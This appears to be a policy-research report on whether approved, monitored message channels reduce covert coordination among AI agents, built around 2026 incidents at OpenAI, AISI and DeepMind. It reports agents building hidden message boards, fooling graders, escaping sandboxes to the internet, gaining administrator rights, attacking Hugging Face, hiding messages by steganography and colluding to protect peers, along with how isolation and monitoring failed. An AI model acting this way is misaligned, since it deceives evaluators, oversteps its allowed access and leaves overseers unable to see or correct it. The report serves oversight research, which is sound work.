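# Do approved, visible channels replace covert coordination among AI agents or add to it?

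## The question and how displacement is measured

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a messaging service. It often works for hours without a person approving each step. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, and these agents usually need some way to exchange messages. In 2026, agents at OpenAI built their own message boards and used them to cheat on tests. One proposed remedy is to give agents a channel that people can read, in the hope that hidden messages will move there. But agents could keep using the old channel alongside the new one, or use the new one to find partners for more hidden activity.

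### Why agents exchange messages

Agents coordinate mostly to divide up work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how a team of 1,000 agents running an Anthropic model took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. Each agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access, and the team was given 60 statements to prove. The agents had to build on one another's results and avoid proving the same thing twice. In Anthropic's earlier work on the same proof, agents had at first lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. So the developers gave the new team a shared database, which the agents used to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.

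The benefit of communication is sometimes less clear. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, against 21 for agents working separately, but they also processed about four times as much text. About half of the 266 were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents were restricted to. Inside those parts, both groups processed about the same amount of text per flaw. Still, the two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so the communicating agents found flaws that the others missed.

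Ordinary products now include such channels too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions Slack Code, which brings agents from several companies into workplace chat channels, and OpenAI's dots, personal agents that work in a space shared with their users' teammates.

### Approved, visible and watched

An approved channel is a means of communication between agents that the responsible developer or operator provides and can inspect. A hidden channel is one that the developer or operator did not provide, does not know of or cannot read. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a hidden channel can be publicly accessible on the internet.

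OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). The messages were public, but it was outside researchers who came across them, in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity, Reuters reported. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with its own tests in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm when it detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network.

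A channel is visible if people outside the group of agents could read it, and watched if a person or a monitoring program actually reads it. The database in the Fermat project was approved and visible. It was also watched, because a classifier checked every shell command before it ran and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. If the developers had kept the logs but switched off the monitors, the database would still have been approved and visible, but not watched.

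Agents can send messages that overseers cannot read even on a monitored channel, by using *steganography*, the practice of concealing information inside ordinary-looking messages. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides such a message into a public meaning and a hidden payload that only the colluding agents can interpret. The payload counts as hidden activity even though it travels on the approved channel, so an operator who treats every message on that channel as activity brought into the open will overstate what the channel has achieved.

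### The displacement rate

Displacement means that activity on an approved channel takes the place of activity on a hidden one. Addition means that it comes on top of hidden activity, which stays the same or grows. Let H0 be the amount of hidden activity without the approved channel, H1 the amount with it, and V the activity on the approved channel itself. The displacement rate is

d = (H0 − H1) / V

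If d = 1, each message on the approved channel replaces one hidden message. If d = 0, the approved messages replace no hidden ones and only add to the total. A value below 0 means that hidden activity is higher with the approved channel than without it, for instance because agents meet on the approved board and then move somewhere private. Values above 1 are also possible, since one public answer might spare twenty agents from asking in secret.

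The closest precedent comes from energy research. York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, tested the natural assumption that each unit of nuclear, hydroelectric or solar energy replaces a unit from coal, oil or gas, using data from most of the world's nations for 1960 to 2009. York's coefficient has the opposite sign to d, where −1 is full replacement and 0 is pure addition. For electricity, the simplest model gave −0.089, which means it took more than 11 kilowatt hours from other sources to displace one from fossil fuels. The strongest result for total energy use was −0.219. *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, a later study of 146 nations up to 2021, also found only partial displacement.

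These numbers do not carry over to AI agents, but York's comparison of hydropower and nuclear power may be relevant. Hydropower displaced less fossil electricity than nuclear power did (−0.099 against −0.221), although the gap was no longer statistically significant once York added further controls. York tentatively attributes the gap to the fact that people also build dams for flood control, irrigation and navigation. An approved channel seems similar, because agents would use it largely to claim tasks and share notes, and most of that traffic would not replace covert communication.

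Suppose a group of agents would send 100 hidden messages a day without an approved channel and, if given one, would send 200 messages a day through it. The table compares three possible outcomes.

| Hidden messages with the channel (H1) | Change in hidden activity | Visible share of all messages | Displacement rate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −30% | 74% | 0.15 |
| 100 | none | 67% | 0 |
| 130 | +30% | 61% | −0.15 |

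Visible traffic makes up most of the total in every row, including the one where the approved channel increased hidden activity. A developer who reports that three fifths of agent messages now pass through a monitored channel has therefore given no evidence that hidden activity fell.

The top row could be misread in a different way, because its rate of 0.15 looks low although hidden activity fell by 30%. The proportional fall equals d × V / H0, here 0.15 × 2. Because V is the denominator of d, a busy channel has a low rate almost by definition. Even if hidden activity had disappeared, d would have been only 0.5, or 0.1 with 1,000 approved messages instead of 200. Such volumes are realistic. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents in the video game Minecraft sent about 5,900 messages in three hours, or nearly 40 per agent per hour.

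The fall in hidden messages is the right figure for judging whether hidden coordination has become a smaller problem. The rate is useful for comparing channels and estimating how much monitoring each requires. At d = 0.15, there are between six and seven approved messages to monitor for each hidden message removed. Projecting the rate to larger volumes would be risky because the agents most willing to switch to the approved channel may well switch first, in which case the next 200 approved messages would displace fewer hidden messages than the first 200 did.

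### Offering a channel and closing one

Offering an approved channel draws activity away from a hidden one that stays open, while closing the hidden channel forces activity off it, whether or not the agents have an approved alternative. The measure for a closure is the return rate, the share of the removed activity that reappears elsewhere. If a developer shuts down a board that carried 100 messages a day and 60 of those messages turn up elsewhere, the return rate is 0.6.

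The change in hidden activity depends on where the 60 turn up. If all 60 go to another hidden site, hidden activity has fallen by 40, and the new site may be harder to find than the old one. If 45 go to an approved channel and 15 to a hidden site, hidden activity has fallen by 85, though the return rate is the same. A developer who opens one channel and closes another on the same day can't tell how much of the combined effect either step would have produced alone.

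York argues that suppressing fossil fuels directly, the energy equivalent of closure, would probably reduce their use much more than new alternatives would. A carbon tax is one example. York infers this from how little the alternatives displaced, as the models don't measure suppression. With agents, the case for closure depends on the return rate, which can be hard to establish. OpenAI cleared a message board in early July 2026, and its agents had another within days. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) presents the clearing as part of a repair that followed an internal investigation. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it. If Anderson is right, nobody at the time counted what the clearing removed, and that count is needed to calculate a return rate.

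Coordination can also return in a form that message counts miss. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private back-channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the return rate measured in messages was zero, but the agents continued to collude by reading a public listings board and matching one another's prices to the penny.

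### What to count, and against what

Messages differ greatly in how much damage they can do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied an unapproved board on which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimate that at the height of the activity, about 60% of these related to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In other messages, agents helped each other solve their assigned tasks in the intended way, which was also unsanctioned but much less serious. One post contained working login credentials for Hugging Face, and a plain count of messages would give it the same weight as a request for advice.

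Counting all hidden messages equally can overstate how much an approved channel reduces harm. Suppose that of 100 hidden messages, 90 are nearly harmless tips and 10 are working exploits (methods of breaking into a system). The approved channel draws off 60 of the tips and none of the exploits, so the number of hidden messages falls by 60%. But if each tip has a weight of 1 and each exploit a weight of 20, the total harm falls from 290 to 230, or about 21%. The factor of twenty is a judgement, and evaluators should settle on such weights before they see the results. They should also be wary of treating an exploit as harmless once it appears on the approved channel, because it can do the same damage there unless someone is watching and steps in.

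The other difficulty is estimating H0, the hidden activity that would have taken place over the same period without the approved channel. Last month's figure is a poor substitute when the number of agents is growing. Suppose agents sent 100 hidden messages a day in March, an approved channel opened on 1 April, and in April they sent 130 hidden messages and 200 approved ones a day. A before-and-after comparison gives d = −0.15, as in the bottom row of the table. But if the developer had meanwhile doubled the number of agents, and hidden traffic would have doubled too without the channel, then H0 is 200 and d is 0.35, so the same observations count in favour of the channel.

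The board that Wijk and colleagues studied had swings of this kind. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity dropped after many runs ended. If OpenAI had opened an approved channel on 10 July, the surge would have looked like addition, and if it had opened one two days later, the decline would have looked like displacement.

York dealt with growing demand by controlling for national income per head and, in some models, for urbanisation, manufacturing and age structure. The models also allowed for lasting differences between nations and for events that affected all of them in a given year. For agents, the obvious controls are how many are running, how long they run and what proportion of their tasks are impossible. The proportion of impossible tasks could matter a good deal, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents that looked for a way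 to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

Counts of hidden activity also depend on search effort, because they include only what someone has found. After the news about the German wiki, volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). If an approved channel had opened that week, known hidden activity would have jumped at the same time, even if the agents had not changed their behaviour. Anyone who uses counts of known messages in the formula has to allow for how hard people were looking at the time, and has to estimate the unseen traffic.

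## The case that approved channels draw activity out of hiding

If agents improvise message boards because they have no proper way to reach one another, giving them one should make most of the improvising unnecessary. In issue 472 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark similarly floats the idea of giving agents a shared communication infrastructure, since they otherwise tend to "jerry-rig" one out of whatever they can reach, such as a software repository or a German wiki.

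Clark was discussing an experiment at Google DeepMind in which cheating spread through a group of 100 agents working on maths problems. The DeepMind researchers recommended "explicit, transparent, and auditable communication primitives", meaning basic messaging functions built into the platform, alongside shared code repositories, so that people could oversee the agents and the agents could audit one another. Clark's remark about jerry-rigging implies that the approved tools would replace improvised ones, but neither of the researchers' reasons implies that hidden communication would fall. Clark also makes the more modest point that people can monitor a known channel for deception and perhaps intervene. That would be useful even if the channel replaced no hidden communication.

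### The argument in steps

Clark leaves most of the reasoning implicit. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Agents communicate because it helps them with their tasks.
2. An approved channel is easier to use and more reliable than an improvised one.
3. Agents pick the channel that serves the task best, and do not avoid one because people can read it.
4. So they will use the approved channel for most of the messages they would otherwise have sent in hiding.
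5. The messages that remain outside are fewer and have fewer innocent explanations, so they stand out.

Conclusion: an approved, watched channel reduces hidden communication and makes the rest easier to find.

This conclusion is about what people can see and leaves open whether they will approve of it. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) treat visibility and authorisation as separate questions in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of the year's incidents. In their view, visibility allows someone to review what an agent did but does not make the action acceptable.

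### The root in crime prevention

Situational crime prevention is a precedent for changing an agent's options without changing the agent. This school of criminology tries to change the setting in which people decide whether to offend. In 1983 the criminologist Ronald Clarke described it as manipulating the immediate environment to reduce opportunities for crime and increase its perceived risks (quoted in *Refresher*, a guide for police). The textbook *Crime Prevention* compares it to providing fewer places where people can smoke. People can still smoke, and smokers like cigarettes as much as before, but they can be expected to smoke less.

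In 2003 Derek Cornish and Clarke sorted 25 techniques for preventing crime into five groups, which increase the effort of offending, increase the risks, reduce the rewards, reduce provocations or remove excuses. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists steering column locks as a way to increase effort, and efficient queues and polite service as ways to reduce frustration. An approved channel is more like the queue than the lock, because it gives an agent stuck on a task somewhere to turn before it probes its surroundings. Lemieux and Abouzeid class tasks with no permitted solution as provocations, and recommend giving agents a "sanctioned exit" from them.

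Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, draws directly on Cornish and Clarke. An escalation channel is a tool that lets an agent report a problem to an authority instead of working around it. Gomez argues that sandboxes and monitors pit the developer's controls against an agent's growing ability to get around them. A reporting tool makes use of that ability, because an agent that can exploit a faulty test can also describe the fault. In Gomez's experiment, reward hacking (earning a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend) fell from 23.6% to 5.3% of runs when agents had both a reporting tool and a written policy.

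Gomez expects such interventions to keep working as agents become more capable. That seems plausible for reporting faults, but less so for messages between agents. A more capable agent can set up a hidden channel more easily, so the approved channel's advantage in convenience would shrink.

Other evidence suggests that small changes in the setting can matter a great deal. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. Five of the models cheated in at least 65% of their runs, but none cheated in 280 further runs once the instructions stated that the specification took priority.

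Most of the 25 techniques of situational crime prevention, though, make offending harder, riskier or less rewarding, so the theory supports closing hidden channels at least as strongly as offering visible ones. In *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) also describes an old objection that physical measures merely suppress the impulse to offend, which then shows itself on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. Criminologists call this displacement, but in this report it corresponds to the return rate, not the displacement rate.

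Lemieux and Abouzeid find similar sequences among AI agents. In one case, a security service blocked an agent from downloading a public dataset, and the agent got the same file from a test server belonging to the agency that published it. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend checking for new routes after every countermeasure. If blocked activity tends to return, the case for an approved channel is stronger, because some of that activity might return there, where people can see it.

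### What would have to be true, and of which agents

OpenAI's evidence largely supports the claim that agents communicate to get their tasks done. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' board, although such unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test. Anderson also concludes that the agents mainly sought out others after getting stuck.

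But to replace the board, an approved channel would have to offer what the agents were looking for. The first message on OpenAI's earlier board asked for a missing file. An approved channel could have supplied the file or alerted someone to the broken task. Wijk and colleagues found, however, that by 10 July most activity on the later board concerned ways to fool the automated scorer. No developer would knowingly provide a channel for that. The test was also meant to measure what each agent could do alone, so even honest requests for help would have spoiled the results.

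An approved channel, where one exists, seems easier to use than a covert one. OpenAI's agents had to write messages into the names of folders, and in training some had encoded them in web addresses. A normal messaging tool would have been simpler. But OpenAI's official collaboration tool connects an agent only with the subagents it launches, so agents working on separate tasks cannot use it to find one another. An approved channel would have to connect agents across tasks to compete with the boards.

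OpenAI also found that in rare cases agents used improvised channels during training even when the official tool was not enabled. This fits the explanation that agents improvise because they have no better option. To test that explanation, OpenAI would need to compare those runs with similar runs with the tool enabled.

An agent might avoid even a convenient channel if having its messages read could harm its interests. Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review every file change, and this had no reliable effect on how often they cheated. A human reader may not deter such agents from using a channel either, though the experiment did not involve communication. Automated graders might still deter agents. OpenAI found that its agents tried to deceive the graders, but found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Such an agent might be indifferent to a human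 reader but avoid any channel that it believes the grader can see. To draw these agents to a channel, the developer would have to keep it separate from the grading, and the agents would have to believe that it was separate.

How easily investigators can find the remaining hidden exploits depends on which messages move to the approved channel. If 60 of the tips move in the earlier example of 90 harmless tips and 10 exploits, exploits rise from 10% to 25% of the hidden messages. An investigator who reads hidden messages at random then has to read four on average to find an exploit, instead of ten. This helps only if someone is searching the places where hidden messages appear.

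Approved channels might also keep some hidden ones from starting by accident. In OpenAI's account of how the improvised channels began, agents often wrote notes into shared systems as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to collaborate. If agents had an approved place for such notes, they would leave fewer of them elsewhere. A private notebook for each agent might serve this purpose as well as a shared board.

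The argument is therefore most convincing for agents that are stuck on a task and need help the developer is willing to give. It is weaker for agents that are stuck and want to cheat, since they cannot openly get what they want on the approved channel. It hardly applies to an agent that seeks to avoid oversight, for example because it is pursuing a goal its developer would reject. Such an agent uses a hidden channel for its secrecy, so a visible one is no substitute, however convenient. The agent could do its routine work on the approved channel and keep planning elsewhere. The displacement rate for its secret messages would then be close to zero, and the approved channel would help only by drawing away other agents' traffic.

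### The argument from training

A separate argument appeared in online discussion in August 2026, after OpenAI described its agents' message boards at a security conference. The worry is that if developers keep closing the channels they can read, training will favour agents whose messages they cannot read. It may then be safer to leave a fairly detectable channel open, whether the developer provided it or found that agents had improvised it. This argument does not depend on agents preferring an approved channel.

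When a monitor blocks readable messages, reinforcement learning can push agents towards disguised ones, because this training method makes behaviour more likely when a high score follows it. Suppose that agents in training send 95 readable messages and 5 disguised ones, all equally useful if they arrive. A monitor stops 90% of the readable messages but only 10% of the disguised ones, so on average 9.5 readable and 4.5 disguised messages get through. Disguised messages then make up 32% of those that can contribute to a high score, compared with 5% without the monitor. Their share could keep growing over many rounds of training.

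One reply was that nothing in OpenAI's case had favoured disguise. The agents used folder names because that was the access they had, and they wrote in plain English. One message that Wijk and colleagues reproduce is full of task codes and underscores but includes the words "CAN YOU SHARE DETAILS". On this view, the agents were under pressure to find messages that ordinary security controls would not block, but that need not create pressure to write messages that another language model could not understand.

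The answer to this reply was that, although there was little pressure towards disguise so far, the agents had rebuilt their board within days of losing it, which suggested pressure towards communication that people do not notice. If developers keep closing channels, disguising text could eventually become easier than finding another place to write openly. Occasional closures by people would probably have little effect. In the example, if the monitor had stopped only 20% of the readable messages, the disguised share would have risen from 5% to less than 6%. Automated monitors can intervene far more often, and OpenAI is now extending its monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, across the training of its frontier models.

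The answer also included the reassuring point that current models seem able to produce steganographic messages only when they have an unmonitored place to work them out. Training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs, so if the agents in the example had sent no disguised messages, the monitor could not have raised the share of such messages.

Anderson makes a related argument that any process that removes groups of agents, whether deliberate monitoring or a chance event like a system reset, tends to leave the more covert and persistent ones. This matters beyond a single episode only if something carries over from the survivors to later agents, such as their notes or training data that describes them. Anderson expects accounts of the OpenAI incident to enter future training data, but does not expect a large effect.

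The closest experimental evidence, cited by Lemieux and Abouzeid, comes from Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning. The models learned to hide their intentions and continued to misbehave. Closing a message board is milder, since the agents lose a source of help but are not penalised for what they wrote. The experiment makes the argument from training more plausible, but it did not test closing channels between agents.

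If a readable channel stays open during training, agents that cheat through it can earn high scores, and training then reinforces the cheating. In one of the training runs for the model that drove the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Lowering an agent's score whenever its messages reveal cheating would penalise agents for being readable and give them a reason to hide their messages, which the open channel was supposed to avoid.

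Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest keeping the signals that developers penalise separate from those they monitor. A developer could read the channel to find impossible tasks and faulty graders and repair them, without penalising agents for what they wrote. A repaired grader would stop rewarding the cheat even if no one could read the messages that spread it.

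## The case that they add to it, the case for isolation, and where the views part

An approved channel might keep agents from learning to disguise their messages, but by using it they might also learn to coordinate where nobody has approved it. Those who expect the second outcome claim that hidden activity would stay the same or grow even if agents used the approved channel.

### How an approved channel could increase hidden coordination

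Approved channels could start adding to covert coordination during training. OpenAI believes that its agents started to improvise channels because training with its own collaboration tool had taught them that working together is useful. Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in AISI's tests, and Anderson suspects that Anthropic uses similar training. Anderson would find this explanation less worrying than the alternative, which is that agents learn covert cooperation as a general strategy for scoring well. But it is the more worrying explanation for anyone proposing an approved channel, because it would make approved collaboration a cause of covert coordination.

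A developer could test this explanation by training two copies of a model, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and then giving both tasks without the tool. If the copy trained with the tool improvised more channels, that would support it. OpenAI's evidence comes from reading agents' reasoning in past training runs, which can show when the habit appeared but not whether it would have appeared without the tool. Even if OpenAI is right, offering a message board only after training would not create the habit. Developers could also include training tasks that agents must do alone, so that agents learn to tell these from collaborative tasks.

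Agents also learn from a shared channel that they have peers. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack had to work this out from traces that others left in a shared service for installing software packages. "We've found other agents!" one of them reasoned on discovering the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. On an approved channel, every agent would know from the start that it had peers, and would have names to write to.

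Knowing about a peer may change an agent's behaviour even if the two never exchange a message. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven models by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. The results suggest that an agent may inflate the performance review of a peer it supervises if a poor review could get that peer shut down.

An experimenter would need three groups of agents to separate the effect of knowing about peers from the effect of an approved channel. The first group is told nothing, the second is told that other agents are running, and the third is told this and given the channel. If hidden messages rise equally in the second and third groups compared with the first, the knowledge causes the increase and the channel does nothing to offset it. If they rise less in the third group, the channel offsets part of the increase.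 In workplace products, agents already know about one another, so an approved channel would reveal little to them.

Cheating can spread through a shared channel as fast as good ideas do. In Google DeepMind's maths experiment, one agent worked out how to fool the grader, and within 27 minutes its method had spread through the agents' shared library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of finding a cheat alone. If they work separately, one agent cheats on average. If they share a channel, the chance that at least one agent finds the cheat and posts it is 63%. If 14 agents then use it, as at DeepMind, the average number of agents that cheat rises to about nine.

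Objections can spread through the same channel. About a quarter of the DeepMind agents began auditing others' work, boycotting or filing complaints. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes both followers and objectors in the Hugging Face attack too. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board, judged the attack unethical and left. Because the board was hidden, their objections reached no one at OpenAI. On an approved channel that someone was reading, those objections might have alerted people to the attack.

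It is unclear how strongly the board influenced agents. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. An approved channel would also reach agents that weren't looking, so more agents would see a posted cheat, but they would probably be less receptive to it on average. An experimenter could post an exploit and an equally useful honest method, then measure how quickly each spreads and how many of the agents that cheat would not have done so alone.

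Cheating that spreads on a watched channel is harmful but not hidden. It adds to hidden coordination if the method that spreads is a way out of the test environment. Agents on OpenAI's message board told one another how to reach the internet, and an agent with internet access can open further channels. The experimenter should therefore also count the hidden channels that appear after the exploit is posted.

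Lastly, agents with something to hide may keep a second channel. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used several. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the outside investigators, counts four message boards in the same package service and at least two more meeting places on the open internet. One of the boards was five hours older than the main one but never became popular. So running several channels seems to take agents little effort. But none of these channels was approved, and Cotra writes that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether agents with an approved channel would also keep a hidden one for their secrets.

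If routine requests moved to the approved channel while exploits and stolen credentials stayed off it, that would suggest agents were sorting their messages by how much they had to hide, especially if the pattern were stronger among agents who knew that people were reading the channel. Sorting alone does not increase hidden activity, but that activity could grow if agents also used the approved channel to find partners for private conversations. Overseers might also search less elsewhere when the approved channel is busy, and they would then find fewer hidden messages even if the true number had risen.

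### The case for isolation

Isolation means running agents so that they cannot communicate with one another. The case for it is simple when agents work on separate tasks. They have no legitimate reason to talk, so the developer should prevent it, monitor their reasoning for attempts, and give them a safe way to stop when they are stuck.

OpenAI's plan after the July attack largely follows this approach. OpenAI calls communication between agents "not problematic behavior on its own", and it trains and deploys agents that talk to one another while working on the same task. But it intends to keep agents isolated in most training and testing. A message board that connected agents across tasks would be a version of what went wrong in July, even if OpenAI provided it.

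OpenAI is moving high-risk work into virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls to keep agents apart. If an agent breaks through the controls around its own machine, those around the wider computing cluster should still hold. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these machines can still reach, because the agents found one another through a shared service. Agents doing high-risk work are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a cached service for workflows that need it.

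Monitors must now read the reasoning of OpenAI's more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This process could take an hour, while the exploit at DeepMind spread in 27 minutes. An isolated agent can also do damage in an hour, but it cannot pass its method to a hundred others. Slow monitoring is a reason to prefer isolation to a shared channel, at least until shutdown is automatic, which OpenAI is working towards.

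OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, and the monitors may do worse on misbehaviour that no one has seen before.

The plan also tries to remove the motive for seeking help. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent that asks for clarification is communicating with the developer, not with its peers. Someone who favours isolation can therefore support an escalation channel and still oppose a shared message board.

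If isolation works, agents have no channel through which to meet, spread exploits or keep secrets. Isolation does not remove a habit of collaboration learned in training, and agents with that habit may keep probing for a way through. OpenAI is therefore building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task even when other agents try to persuade them otherwise. AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI also announced a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, including new ways in which models coordinate with one another.

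### Teamwork and leaks

Isolation can mean giving up the benefits of teamwork. Anthropic argues that simple groups of agents are already useful for problems that split easily into parallel parts, and that agents must learn to coordinate as they move into harder settings. This argument has limited force against OpenAI's plan, which lets agents on the same task communicate, but it matters more when separate tasks overlap. Anderson notes that many agents at a leading AI company may work in a single code repository. Two agents with unrelated assignments could break each other's work unless one can warn the other. They can also read each other's code comments, so the developer could isolate them only by giving each a private copy and merging the changes later.

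A more serious problem with isolation is that it has already failed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in July too. After an outage in the package service on 4 July, its staff removed a shared login credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes they knew of and restricted the requests agents could make. By 8 July agents were using the service to exchange messages again.

One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on a machine with no connection to the internet or to other machines. Such isolation is probably right for some tests. OpenAI's agents needed to install software, but a developer could give each agent its own copy of the packages instead of access to a shared service.

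Other tasks need a live connection. Clark reports that the agents on the German site wrote 18,000 posts during a task that involved retrieving information from the web. Cutting those agents off from the web would have made the task impossible, and any page that two agents can edit may become a message board. Serving stored copies of pages would help if agents could only read them. But in May, OpenAI's agents sent write requests through the company's web cache, which serves such copies, and created a repository on Hugging Face.

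These failures show that isolation is hard, but not that it is hopeless. In the old system, many agents shared a credential for the same service, while OpenAI has designed the new one assuming that agents may compromise any single part of it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the incident, praises some of the plan's "prosaic" measures but criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The criticism has some force if agents keep looking for one another, because each repair would then last only until they find the next gap.

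Developers can also combine isolation with an approved channel. Anthropic did this in the Fermat project, where agents could coordinate through a monitored database and had few other places to do so. Combining the two narrows the disagreement, but the views still differ on which agents should get a channel. OpenAI would give one only to agents that share a task, while anyone hoping to draw hidden activity into the open would also need to give one to agents that don't.

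### Agents with many owners

Both proposals assume that someone is in charge of all the agents. This is true in a company's own tests but not among consumer agents. If one person's agent negotiates with a shop's agent and a rival buyer's agent, three owners and perhaps three AI developers are involved, and none of them can require the others to use a particular channel. Isolating the agents wouldn't work either, because dealing with other agents is part of their job.

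In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Law compare the situation to a fishing fleet that hears a warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, while ten carry on and return with a catch. If nobody enforces the warning, fewer boats may turn back next time. Use of a watched channel could decline in the same way, since an owner who accepts its delays and scrutiny may lose business to owners who do not.

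Owners can also have good reasons to keep their agents' messages private. A buyer does not want the seller to learn the highest price they would pay, and a patient may not want strangers to read their medical record. Some messaging services already promise agents this privacy. A private message between consumer agents is therefore much weaker evidence of misconduct than one between agents in an isolated test. It may also be unclear whether the channel counts as hidden, since one owner may have set it up without the other knowing.

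The companies that supply the models may be the nearest thing to an operator. A model reads each message its agent receives and writes each one it sends, so a company that runs the model on its own servers can in principle see both sides of the agent's conversations, whatever service carries them. But it cannot see messages among other companies' agents, or those of a model that an owner runs at home. Cloud and payment companies could add their own records, but these would also cover only part of the activity.

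The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* therefore calls for oversight that still works when agents serve different parties and overseers see only part of what happens. The foundation wants to fund limits on how fast agents can act, and tools that detect collusion from incomplete records and trace failures to particular agents. These tools would not require everyone to use the same channel.

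A company could still offer a monitored channel and try to attract owners with identity checks, reliable delivery and records that help settle disputes. But it would then have to persuade owners as well as agents to use the channel. Experiments in which one developer controls every agent would be a poor guide to how many owners would join.

### Five questions on which the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

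1. **Why do agents use hidden channels?** If they are stuck and have no proper way to get help, an approved channel could remove much of the need, and so could repairing the task. If collaboration is a habit from training, another channel may reinforce it. If agents want secrecy, a visible channel offers them nothing.

2. **Does a legitimate alternative replace misconduct?** An agent that can report an impossible task may stop there, or it may file the report and cheat anyway. OpenAI's plan depends on the answer as much as the case for approved channels does, because rewarding agents for stopping safely helps only if they then stop cheating.

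3. **Do those with something to hide use a channel that they know others are watching?** If they do, perhaps because it is convenient, monitoring can catch serious cases. If they do not, the approved channel will collect mostly harmless messages. The answer may also depend on whether the watcher is a person or an automated grader.

4. **Does closing a channel end the activity or move it?** A low return rate favours isolation. A high one favours an approved channel only if the activity returns there, and not on another hidden site.

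5. **Does an approved channel itself spread coordination?** A channel could reduce hidden messages this month and still do harm if it teaches agents to look for partners wherever they go. If the habit forms in training, it may not show until the next model, and an experiment that lasts a week would miss it.

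## How OpenAI's agents built unapproved message boards in 2026

OpenAI's incidents of 2026 bear mainly on the first of these questions, why agents use hidden channels. Between May and July, the company's agents left messages for one another on an internal software service called Artifactory and on a German wiki, though nobody had set up either for that purpose. For Artifactory, investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. The researchers who found the wiki had only the messages, so any conclusions about the agents' motives there are weaker.

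### A note about a missing file

OpenAI's agents installed software in their sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) from a package service called Artifactory. Their shared login also let them save files there, so they could leave messages without breaking into anything.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note asking for it, though it doubted this would work. According to OpenAI, other agents probing Artifactory found such notes the next day and added their own requests. Over the following weeks, the notes grew into a message board.

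By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information on the board. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board again. They traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory. Responders found the next day that agents had gained administrator rights, and on 6 July they brought a fresh copy of Artifactory online with no messages on it.

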